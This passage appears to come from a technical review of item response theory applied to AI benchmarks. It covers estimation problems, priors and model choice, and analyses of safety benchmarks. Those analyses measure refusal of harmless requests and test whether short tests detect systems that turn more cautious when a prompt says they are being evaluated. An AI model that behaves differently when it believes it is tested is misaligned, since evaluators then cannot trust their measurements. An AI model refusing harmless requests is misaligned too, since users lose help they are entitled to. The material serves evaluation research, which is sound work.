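*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PSN-IRT, a neural method developed partly because the usual assumption of normally distributed abilities may not hold for AI systems. It uses one small neural network to map each system's identity to an ability, and another to map each item's identity to its four 4PL parameters. The 4PL formula converts these five numbers into a chance of success, and training adjusts both networks to make the observed answers as probable as possible.

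The item network receives each question's identification number, not its text, so it can learn about a question only from the answers. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that used a numerical representation of the text, but it predicted answers slightly worse.

PSN-IRT was fitted to 12 systems' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. With four parameters per item, the model has 167,484 item parameters and 502,452 answers to estimate them from, or three answers per parameter. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 different patterns, so on average at least ten items share each pattern. The answers provide no reason to assign different parameters to two items with the same pattern. The network's shared layers and a penalty on large weights restrict the estimates, but these restrictions come from the method's design and add no evidence about the items.

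The consistency proof by Peng and colleagues gives little reason to trust the estimates here, because the matrix has about 3,500 items per system and the model has four parameters per item instead of one.

PSN-IRT did predict answers well. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 60% of the answers, about seven per item, and it predicted 80.0% of the held-out answers correctly. Four standard ways of fitting the 4PL predicted between 70.7% and 72.1% correctly. This is good evidence that the network works better with sparse data than the standard methods.

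This result is weaker evidence that each item needs four parameters. Deep-IRT, an earlier neural method that extends the 1PL, predicted 79.7% of answers correctly and was slightly better at giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. The comparison did not include a conventional 1PL. The standard methods may have done badly only because they had to estimate four parameters from seven answers.

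Zhou and colleagues also ranked the systems on two separate subsets of the test data and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. PSN-IRT scored a perfect 1, against 0.97 for three of the four standard fits. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so at 0.97 the two rankings disagreed on only one pair. The systems ranged from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3, so most pairs were easy to order.

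To test the item parameters, they refitted PSN-IRT to random subsets of the items and compared the results with the full fit. The correlations were between 0.74 and 0.95. The same twelve systems supplied the answers each time, so each item had exactly the same answers in both fits. The correlation of 0.74 was for difficulty when they used half the items, so the estimated difficulties changed considerably even though the answers didn't. The test also doesn't show how the estimates would change with twelve different systems.

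*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) runs a tougher test with far more systems. It splits 1,000 open-weight systems at random into two groups of 500 and estimates the difficulties of all 14,042 MMLU items separately in each. The two sets of difficulties correlate at 0.992. The systems cover only 50 combinations of base family and size, so having close relatives in both groups probably raised the agreement. Even so, 500 answers per item are clearly enough to estimate difficulty well, while twelve give much less precise estimates.

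The shortage of answers also affects one of the main conclusions of *Lost in Benchmarks?*, that existing benchmarks lack hard questions. Zhou and colleagues found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the best systems had abilities well above 3. But when a strong system fails an item, the 4PL can fit the failure with either a high difficulty or a low upper limit. For example, a system with an ability of 3 has a 27% chance of correctly answering an item with b = 4, a = 1 and an upper limit of 1, and the same chance on an item with b = 1, a = 2 and an upper limit of 0.27. A system with an ability of 0 has a 2% chance on the first item and a 3% chance on the second. Twelve answers can't distinguish the first item, which looks very hard, from the second, which looks moderately easy but flawed.

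Zhou and colleagues did find a practical use for the estimates. They selected the 1,000 most informative items and ranked the strong systems by their answers to those items. The τ between this ranking and one based on people's votes was 0.90, compared with 0.24 when they used all the items. These values imply that they compared seven systems, so the number of pairs in the same order as in the vote-based ranking rose from 13 to 20 out of 21. Seven systems are a small sample, but the votes were not used in the fit, so this is better evidence than internal stability.

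Choosing the items with the highest discrimination worked much less well. On the top 1,000, the variance of the strong systems' scores rounded to 0.0000. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately included four weak systems alongside eight strong ones, and the most discriminating items were those that separated the two groups.

### When equal weights do better

If there are too few answers to estimate discrimination well, an analyst can give every item the same weight, as the 1PL does. Frederic Lord, a founder of IRT, calculated when this is the better choice. "Small N Justifies Rasch Methods" appeared in *Proceedings of the 1979 Computerized Adaptive Testing Conference* (Weiss, 1980), and he returned to the argument in a book chapter, *Small N Justifies Rasch Model* (Lord, 1983).

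Lord assumed that the 2PL was true, so items differed in discrimination. He compared two estimates of a person's expected score on a short test. One was the number of correct answers, which weights all items equally. The other used the 2PL, with item parameters estimated from a separate sample of N people. The table gives the sampling variance of each estimate on one of his ten-item tests. A smaller variance means a more precise estimate.

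| Person's ability | Number correct | 2PL, parameters from 100 people | 2PL, parameters from 300 people | 2PL, parameters known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Even knowing the item parameters exactly reduced the variance by only 7% to 15%. Errors in the estimated parameters reduce that gain, and with a sample of 100 people they eliminated it at an ability of −2. Lord concluded that on tests of 10 and 15 items, equal weights may be slightly better when fewer than 100 or 200 people are available to estimate the parameters. Bert Green, who discussed the paper at the conference, thought a result like this was inevitable because weights estimated from small samples are uncertain.

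These thresholds don't carry over directly to benchmarks. With 1,000 items, errors in the individual weights partly average out, so fewer systems may be enough. But Lord's calculation favoured the 2PL in ways that a benchmark analysis would not. He treated the sample's abilities as known when he calculated the errors in the item parameters. He also scored a person who was not in the sample, whereas the systems on a leaderboard are usually the same ones used to estimate the weights.

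Bulut compared the 1PL and 2PL models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, using 166 runs by coding agents. The 2PL fitted better even after a penalty for its extra parameters, yet the two models' ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995. With that correlation, an agent's two estimates typically differ by about a tenth of the standard deviation of abilities, or roughly 0.18 logits, which is larger than the median standard error of 0.14. The choice of model therefore made little difference to the broad ranking, but it could change the order of agents with similar abilities.

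### When missing results make averages misleading

Equal weights are a reasonable default when every system answers the same items. If systems answer different items, a plain average can be very inaccurate because it ignores how hard each system's items were.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this problem in four settings. In three of them, some results were missing, and a strong system had results mainly for hard items while a weak one had results only for easy items. Kang used rank correlation to compare the true ranking with rankings based on simple averages and on the 2PL, where a correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right.

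| Simulated setting | Results present | Rank correlation, averages | Rank correlation, 2PL | Average answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 6,000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 | 1,300 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 | 6,000 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 | about 2,700 |

Kang then varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulties across 150 combinations. In the worst case, with 70% of results missing and difficulties spread over five units, the correlation for average scores fell to 0.24. The 2PL's mean correlation was at least 0.993 in every combination. When results were missing at random, the lowest correlation for average scores was 0.77, so most of the drop came from strong and weak systems taking different items.

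Comparisons do need to allow for difficulty, but these simulations make the 2PL look more reliable than it would be on a typical AI benchmark. Kang generated the data from a 2PL, as the paper acknowledges, so the fitted model had exactly the right form. The simulated tests also had only 4 to 10 items, and each system attempted each item between 100 and 1,000 times. This gave the 2PL more than a thousand answers from which to estimate each item's two parameters (last column of the table), compared with a few dozen on a benchmark that records one answer per system.

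Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between systems, so a method could double every difference in ability and still score 1.000. The study therefore supports using IRT to rank systems that have taken different items, but it doesn't test whether the estimated gaps or their standard errors are right. With a complete matrix, averages also ranked the systems perfectly, and Kang recommends using averages when more than 95% of results are present and difficulties vary little.

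### Checking recovery with one's own fitted model

A published simulation may not resemble the benchmark that an evaluator has. According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues recommend that analysts simulate from their own fitted model. The check has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the real response matrix and save the estimated abilities and item parameters.
2. Treat those estimates as the truth. Calculate each system's chance of passing each item and draw a 1 or a 0 with that probability, leaving gaps wherever the real matrix has them.
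3. Refit the model to the simulated matrix with the same software, priors and settings.
4. Put the two sets of estimates on the same scale and compare their order, the size of their gaps and how often the 95% intervals contain the values used in step 2.
5. Repeat the last three steps many times, so that a single lucky or unlucky draw doesn't decide the result.

The check would reveal the doubling in the earlier example of joint estimation with two systems, because the analyst would simulate from a gap of 0.56 and get back a gap of about 1.1. An analyst can also give two systems the same ability in step 2 and count how often the refit shows a significant difference between them. If the standard errors are correct, this should happen about 5% of the time in a test at the 5% level.

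The fourth step needs care because a change of unit can look like bias. Green discussed a simulation by Michael Waller in which the true discriminations averaged 1.0 and the estimates averaged 1.27. The simulated abilities had a standard deviation of 1.18, which the software rescaled to 1, and this alone raises the average discrimination to 1.18. The remaining 0.09 might have been bias or chance. Waller had simulated only one dataset, which Green said was not enough for a Monte Carlo study.

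Bulut ran a version of the check before analysing the coding agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, prompts and retries. Bulut extended the 1PL so that an agent's ability is the sum of an effect for the language model, one for the scaffold and one for their pairing. The tasks' difficulties come from a shared normal distribution, which keeps the difficulty estimates from becoming extreme when there are few answers.

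Each simulated leaderboard had 15 language models, 6 scaffolds and either 200 or 500 tasks. Agents covered 30% or 60% of the 90 possible model-scaffold pairs, so some leaderboards had only 27 agents. Across 160 leaderboards, the average correlation between estimated and true values was 0.99 for ability and 0.96 for difficulty. The estimated spread of the language-model effects was also close to the true spread, so the fit didn't noticeably stretch the scale. Twenty-seven systems can therefore be enough for accurate estimates when each item has one parameter and the analyst's assumptions are correct.

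In the same check, the scaffold effects were harder to recover, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 depending on how much scaffolds and pairs really varied. For pairs that had not been run, the 95% intervals contained the true ability only 82% to 92% of the time. Bulut attributes this to standard errors that understate the uncertainty when there are only six scaffolds.

The simulated leaderboards were easier to analyse than the full SWE-bench leaderboard, whose 166 runs cover only about 2% of the possible pairs of language model and scaffold. Of its 111 language models, 93 appear in only one scaffold. Bulut therefore puts more trust in a subset of 35 runs in which language models and scaffolds overlap. In that subset, language models account for an estimated 81% of the variance in ability. Bulut simulated data from this fitted model 100 times and refitted it each time, which gave an uncertainty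 interval of 54% to 93%. This interval includes the error from estimating the tasks' difficulties.

A model can pass the recovery check and still be wrong about the real data, because the simulated answers follow its assumptions perfectly. They contain no near-copies of items, no second skill and no scoring errors. By comparing task-level files with reported scores, Bulut found two SWE-bench runs in which they disagreed. One file marked every task as failed, although the reported score was 69.6%. Simulations from the fitted model would not have revealed these mismatches, and leaving the two runs in would have raised the estimated variance of the pair effect from 0.29 to 1.67.

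## Eight safety benchmarks and 192 systems: how priors change which questions appear to separate systems

With nearly 200 systems, an analyst can estimate most items' difficulty fairly well. Discrimination is harder to estimate, and the highest estimates are the least trustworthy. They also matter the most, because the 2PL gives high-discrimination items the most weight and evaluators choose those items for short tests.

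In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they tested 192 AI systems on eight safety benchmarks. The systems ranged from small open-weight models to versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and each answered each item once. They dropped unanswered items and those that every system passed or every system failed, which left 5,067. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark by marginal maximum likelihood, then held the item parameters fixed and estimated each system's ability with a standard normal prior. For AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the 2PL has 1,040 item parameters to estimate from at most 192 answers per item.

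### Why discrimination can run to infinity

Suppose four systems have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the two stronger ones pass a given item. By symmetry, the best-fitting difficulty is 0. The table shows the probability of these four results at different values of the item's discrimination.

| Discrimination (a) | Probability of the four answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 48% |
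| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 99% |

A steeper curve always fits better, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, and the value the software reports depends on when it stops. With 192 systems, this should happen mainly on easy items that only the two or three weakest systems fail.

Even finite estimates can be far too high. *Estimability before accuracy* (Özdemir, 2026) simulated classroom tests with 20 items whose true discriminations were between 1 and 2. Among the fits that succeeded, the largest of the 20 discrimination estimates averaged 5.77 with 40 test-takers and 2.64 with 200. With 40 test-takers, more than half of the fits failed.

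The same thing happens with real AI systems. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted a 2PL model to 29 systems' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Depending on the starting values, between 14% and 26% of the questions had estimated discriminations above 5, which they capped at 5.

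### Picking the best items picks lucky errors

An evaluator who wants a short test will naturally choose the items with the highest estimated discrimination. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest estimates tend to be ones that are much too high.

Suppose all 520 AdvBench items had a true discrimination of 1 and a pass rate of 90%. With 96 systems, each item's estimated discrimination would have a standard error of about 0.4. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 25 highest estimates would average about 2.3, even though all the items have the same true discrimination. In a second group of 96 systems, those 25 items would average about 1.1, or 47% of the first average.

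Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made this comparison with real answers. They split the systems at random into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. The table gives averages over ten random splits, with and without priors on the item parameters.

| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Discrimination retained with priors |
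|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Therefore, without priors, most of the apparent discrimination of the best items was error. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the unregularized fits reached the software's iteration limit on most benchmarks. With more iterations, the highest estimates would probably have grown further and the retained share would have fallen.

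Priors helped a great deal, but the first-half estimates were still about 1.5 times the second-half estimates on AdvBench and 1.3 times on HarmBench. The final analysis uses all the systems, so its errors should be smaller than these.

High retention doesn't prove the estimates are right. A prior strong enough to force every discrimination to 1 would achieve 100% retention and remove all real differences between items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which is evidence against such heavy shrinkage. The 192 systems also include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, so random splits put closely related systems in both halves. Retention could be lower with systems from new developers.

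### How the two priors work

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination (*a*), so the logarithm of *a* follows a normal curve. This keeps *a* above zero and makes very large values improbable. The paper doesn't give the width of the prior. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a study of rubrics for grading open-ended answers, uses a log-normal prior centred on *a* = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, so 95% of discriminations should lie between 0.38 and 2.7.

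With that prior, the item that split four systems perfectly gets an estimated discrimination of about 1.3 instead of infinity. If there were ten systems at each of the four abilities and the split were still perfect, the estimate would be about 3.8, because more answers reduce the influence of the prior. But when the split is perfect, the estimate is finite only because of the prior, so a wider prior would give a higher estimate.

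The second prior is a normal distribution on the item's intercept. The 2PL's a(θ − b) can be written as aθ + d, where the intercept d = −ab is the log-odds that a system of ability 0 passes. If almost every system passes an item, the intercept that best fits the answers may be very large, and the prior pulls the estimate back. The prior doesn't limit difficulty directly, because difficulty, b = −d/a, also depends on discrimination. An item with d = 3, which a system of ability 0 passes 95% of the time, has a difficulty of −2 if its discrimination is 1.5 and −10 if its discrimination is 0.3.

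An analyst can also estimate the centre and width of the priors from the items. König, Spoden and Frey (2022) tested this approach in simulations in *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*. The method pulls each item's estimated discrimination towards the average, and pulls more strongly when the items appear to have similar discriminations. With suitable settings, it gave unbiased estimates with only 50 test-takers, whereas the usual advice for a 2PL is at least 500. Its discrimination estimates were also more accurate than those from marginal maximum likelihood. These results assume that the discriminations follow the kind of distribution specified, which nobody has established for safety prompts.

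### What an inflated discrimination does to the standard error

Item information is a²P(1 − P), so doubling the discrimination at a given P quadruples the information and halves the standard error. Suppose two systems are 0.8 apart on a full benchmark, and an evaluator wants to know whether a 25-item test could distinguish them. Each item has a true discrimination of 1, and P is roughly 0.5 for both systems.

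| Quantity | True discrimination, a = 1 | Overestimate, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from 25 items | 6.25 | 25 |
| Standard error of one ability | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Expected z for a gap of 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The overestimate leads the evaluator to expect a z well above 1.96, so the test looks easily good enough. But when the two systems take the test, the curves are too steep for their answers, and the estimated gap is about 0.4 instead of 0.8. The actual z is therefore still about 1.4.

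Overestimating how well items separate systems does more harm when the two systems being compared were in the sample used to estimate the item parameters. The extra weight then goes to items that the higher-scoring system happened to get right and the lower-scoring one got wrong, which widens the gap between them.

Adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the answers so far, are especially vulnerable because they select the item with the highest estimated information. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated adaptive tests of 20 to 40 items from a pool of 300. When they treated the estimated item parameters as exact, ability estimates were biased by up to 40% of a standard deviation, with the largest bias when only 100 people had answered each item. A Bayesian method that averaged over many plausible values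 of the item parameters removed up to 84% of the bias, and almost none remained with 300 or more people per item. The 192 systems in the safety study fall between those two sample sizes.

The risk also grows when a test uses a smaller share of the available items. Fink and colleagues used between one in 15 and one in 7.5 of the items available to them. A ten-item test drawn from the 1,318 items of OR-Bench-Hard, one of the eight safety benchmarks, uses one in 132. But the damage can be small. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)*, a study of a health questionnaire, found that items with higher estimated discriminations had much larger standard errors, but that penalizing the highest estimates would hardly have changed the items' order.

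### What AIC and BIC can establish

The 2PL always fits at least as well as the 1PL because it has an extra parameter for every item. AIC and BIC penalize those extra parameters. Under either criterion, the 2PL is worthwhile if twice its gain in log-likelihood exceeds the total penalty, which is 2 per extra parameter for AIC and ln(n) per extra parameter for BIC, where n is the sample size.

On all eight safety benchmarks, AIC favoured the 2PL and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. BIC favoured the 1PL on all but Health-ORSC. The published differences imply that the improvement in fit per added parameter ranged from 2.6 on OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA to 5.7 on Health-ORSC. The improvement exceeded AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter on every benchmark, but exceeded BIC's penalty of about 5.1 only on Health-ORSC.

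That penalty sets n to the number of systems, about 170 per benchmark, which is the usual convention for marginal likelihood. If n were the number of answers, the penalty would be more than 10 and BIC would favour the 1PL on all eight benchmarks.

Standard theory predicts an average gain of about 1 per added parameter if the true discriminations are equal. The observed gains are good evidence that at least some items differ. The extremely small p-values are less reliable, because the theory assumes few parameters relative to the sample. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) proves that when this assumption fails in logistic regression, the usual p-values are far too small. That result doesn't give a correction for these tests, because an item response model isn't an ordinary regression. An analyst could get one by simulating answers from the fitted 1PL,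 fitting both models to them and recording how large a gain arises by chance.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set aside the BIC result partly because the estimated discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark, but estimates would vary even if every item had the same true discrimination. If 520 items all had a true discrimination of 1 and a pass rate of 90%, estimates from 170 systems would typically run from about 0.4 to 2.5, a sixfold range. The likelihood-ratio gains are better evidence of real variation because they can be compared with the gains expected by chance.

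Rejecting equal discriminations also doesn't show that the 2PL has estimated each one well. The rejection could come from a few very different items, groups of near-identical prompts, or a second ability that affects some of the items. It is more useful to test whether the 2PL predicts new answers better than the 1PL. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used held-out systems to choose the number of abilities, after finding that AIC kept improving with every ability they added, but they did not report the same test for the 1PL and 2PL. On other data, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) found that BIC favoured richer models in three of four categories where the 1PL predicted held-out answers better.

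The choice may matter little for a broad ranking, as it did for the coding agents on SWE-bench. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), AIC and BIC both favoured the 2PL, but the 1PL and 2PL ability estimates correlated at 0.977.

The evidence against the 3PL and 4PL comes from less reliable fits. AIC favoured the 3PL only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge passes some unsafe answers, which would act like a guessing floor. On AdvBench and OR-Bench-Hard, the published differences imply that the 3PL fitted worse than the 2PL. This should be impossible at the maximum, because a 3PL with no guessing is a 2PL. The priors on the guessing floor may explain part of this. The 4PL also fitted worse than the 3PL on several benchmarks, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute to failed optimization. These comparisons are a good reason not to use the richer models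 with 170 systems, but they don't rule out guessing or occasional slips.

### One safety ability would mostly measure refusal

A separate 2PL for each benchmark gives every system eight abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to see whether a smaller number of underlying factors could explain the correlations between the eight. They used the 134 systems with a valid score on every item.

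One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted the data poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of the mismatch between predicted and observed correlations, was 0.32, and only values below 0.06 count as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. With three factors, the CFI, another measure of fit, reached 0.97, above the usual threshold of 0.95. The table shows how the benchmarks grouped.

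| Benchmark | Rewarded behaviour | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model | refusal strictness, reversed |
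| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | text-similarity score | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string matching | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | safe handling of harm in context | string matching | contextual harm |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Systems that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. When the researchers fitted a single ability to all the items, it was strongly and positively related to HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and negatively related to OR-Bench-Hard.

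Suppose system X refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 40% of harmless ones, while system Y refuses 85% and answers 90%. The plain averages are 67.5% for X and 87.5% for Y, but a single ability dominated by refusal would put X first. The number of refusal items in the collection would then decide which system looks safer, whether or not the 2PL allows negative discriminations. If it allows only positive ones, it gives the harmless requests little weight because the answers to them contradict the main pattern. If it allows negative ones, it counts refusing a harmless request as a sign of safety.

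A plain average has problems too. It counts similar refusal benchmarks several times, and it lets gains in refusal cancel losses in helpfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking of systems by their average on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. The reversed average is easier to measure because all three parts reflect strictness. But it rewards systems for refusing harmless requests, so it would be a poor safety score. As the researchers say, any combined score involves choosing how to weigh complying with harmful requests against refusing harmless ones.

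There is strong evidence for more than one ability, but weaker evidence for exactly three. In the item-level fit, adding a second ability improved the log-likelihood of held-out systems' answers by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, but BIC favoured two abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

The names of the factors are also uncertain, because the groups of benchmarks line up with the scoring methods. Language models scored all four refusal benchmarks, and string matching scored both contextual-harm benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, was grouped with TruthfulQA instead of the other refusal benchmarks. Some of the correlations may come from errors that a scoring method repeats across benchmarks. Rescoring all the answers with one judge would help distinguish these errors from real differences in behaviour.

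The factors also depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 systems on ten safety and six reasoning benchmarks and found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias usually classed as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. Scores on WMDP, which counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safe, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. A combined score that included WMDP could therefore rise because a system had become less capable.

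### Short tests that work on new systems

The best evidence for the safety study's item estimates comes from systems that were not used to produce them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated item parameters and chose items using 75% of the systems, then tested how well those items reproduced full-benchmark results for the other 25%. They repeated this over 20 random splits and compared each short test with 100 random sets of items of the same size. The table shows the results for three fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor.

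| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items did better in every comparison, though only slightly for contextual harm. Adaptive tests did better still at very short lengths. With about ten items, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random items, and their rankings correlated with the full benchmarks' rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. Using so few items would cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97% to 99% and let a developer test every checkpoint during training.

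These results show that the estimated discriminations contain useful information, even if many of the highest ones are too high. The held-out tests did not check whether the values themselves are accurate, which matters for calculating standard errors but not for selecting items, where a rough ordering is enough.

The advantage also fades as tests get longer. At 25 items it had fallen to between 4% and 21%, and by 50 items random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run 50 items on a single benchmark may therefore gain little from IRT. For the average of all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, adaptive selection had less error than random sampling at every length tested. Random sampling needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones, and the two methods converged beyond 100 items.

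### Separating 99.5% of pairs

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also report that a 40-item ability test distinguishes 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of systems on at least one benchmark. They developed the test to detect when a provider has secretly replaced one system with another. For that purpose, a difference on any benchmark is useful, regardless of which system looks safer.

The figure is much weaker evidence of how precise one 40-item test is. If the 40 items have a discrimination of 1 and both systems have a 50% chance of passing each item, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.45, and the gap must reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. If abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, 47% of pairs would be closer than 0.88 on one benchmark, but only 0.2% would be that close on all eight if the benchmarks were unrelated. The real benchmarks are correlated,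 so the benefit would be smaller, but tests that each miss nearly half the pairs could still separate almost all of them on at least one benchmark, using 320 items in total.

Running eight tests instead of one makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly separating equal systems and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight does so is 34%. At a 10% error rate per test, it is 57%. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test would need a z threshold of about 2.73 instead of 1.96.

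The paper describes its threshold as the smallest ability gap a 40-item test can resolve at a given ability level, estimated from how easily pairs of systems in the study are confused. Neither the main text nor the appendices give the size of that gap or its false-alarm rate, and the paper doesn't mention correcting for the eight chances to find a separation. Readers can't tell how many of the separations would remain under a stricter threshold. Most would probably remain, because the systems vary so widely in size and developer that few pairs are close to equal. The doubtful separations would be between similar systems, such as two versions from one developer, which are often the pairs a buyer or auditor cares about.

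The test failed to separate 41 pairs, of which 24 came from the same developer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that even these pairs gave different scored answers on a median of 1,052 items, and that every pair in the study differed on at least 284. But some disagreement is ordinary variation. When they reran the same systems, the scored answers changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items, or about 200 items on that benchmark alone. A separate item-by-item test that allowed for this variation correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct systems.

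The 40-item test is more reliable for large changes. When a system prompt said that systems were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, their estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69, about twice the 0.88 in the example above, and the test flagged 84% of those runs. When the extra caution applied only to some requests, estimated ability rose by only 0.24 to 0.35. A different check, based on passes and failures that don't fit a system's overall ability, caught at least 90% of those runs while wrongly flagging 10% of unaltered systems.

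Repeated runs could also provide the missing false-alarm rate. An evaluator could give an unchanged system the 40-item tests twice and count how often the results on at least one benchmark appear to come from two different systems.

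## Safety scores near 100%: how 67 systems above 95% came to span five units of ability

Similar systems are hardest to tell apart on a benchmark that nearly all of them pass. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 systems that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed gave safe answers to more than 95% of the items. The 2PL ability estimates for those 67 still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues concluded that IRT can separate systems whose percentages are close together, and that systems scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by "nearly five standard units". They saw the same effect among 19 systems on HarmBench and, on a smaller scale, on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests.

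The difference between the two ends of this range is real, but most of the finer distinctions near the top are based on too few failures to support them.

### From graded replies to abilities

The replies came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard at Stanford. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the leaderboard's first version, which tested 24 systems on five benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade each reply, and the leaderboard averages their grades.

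Spagliardi and colleagues converted each grade for replies to 1,000 Anthropic Red Team prompts into a 1 or a 0. A reply counted as safe only if it received the highest safety grade, so one that a judge found slightly too forthcoming counted the same as one with full instructions for a crime.

They used the default priors of the py-irt software package for the item parameters. These are a standard normal distribution for each difficulty and a wide log-normal distribution for each discrimination. In the second step of their fit, they held the item parameters fixed and used maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation with a standard normal prior on each ability.

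The results don't fit what "standard units" suggests, which is that one unit is one standard deviation of the systems' abilities. Under a standard normal curve, 12% of systems would have abilities above 1.19, but at least 87% of these systems are at or above that value. The top system has an ability of 6.06. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* (2020), a study of a disability assessment, reports that scores more than five standard deviations from the mean are expected only once in 1.7 million.

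The priors probably explain the mismatch. Because most items are easy, abilities have to exceed difficulties by several logits. A fit can raise the abilities or lower the difficulties, but the priors penalize every parameter that moves away from zero. Raising the abilities incurs a smaller total penalty because there are only 77 of them, compared with 1,000 difficulties. Hierarchical priors, which estimate the average difficulty from the data, would reduce this effect. PyPI's *py-irt* page lists them as an option, and Hofmann and colleagues used them in the method that this study adapted.

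### One failure against forty-three

The system that scored 0.999 is safer than the one that scored 0.957, on these prompts and with these judges. If all 1,000 items count, the first gave one unsafe reply and the second gave 43. If they never failed the same item, there are 44 items that only one of them failed. The chance that two equally safe systems would divide those failures at least as unevenly as 43 to 1 is about 5 in a trillion. The result would be just as clear if the systems shared a failure.

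The percentages alone already show this. What IRT adds is a size for the gap, and that size is much less certain than its direction. If every item had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the maximum-likelihood gap would be

ln(999/1) − ln(957/43) = 6.91 − 3.10 = 3.80 logits,

with a standard error of

√(1/43 + 1/957 + 1/1 + 1/999) = 1.01.

The 95% interval for the difference between the two systems runs from 1.8 to 5.8 logits. This corresponds to the first system having between 6 and more than 300 times the second's odds of an unsafe reply. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the single failure.

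The gap also depends on how the model distributes difficulty among the items. Suppose 950 items are so easy that no system ever fails them, and the other 50 are equally hard. The first system then passes 7 of the 50 hard items and the second passes 49. The gap becomes ln(49/1) − ln(7/43) = 5.71 logits, although both safety scores are unchanged. A range of five units can therefore come from ordinary differences in item difficulty, without any error in the fit. But a range of that size doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in risk, because the same two percentages could also produce a range of less than four units.

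### One failure against three

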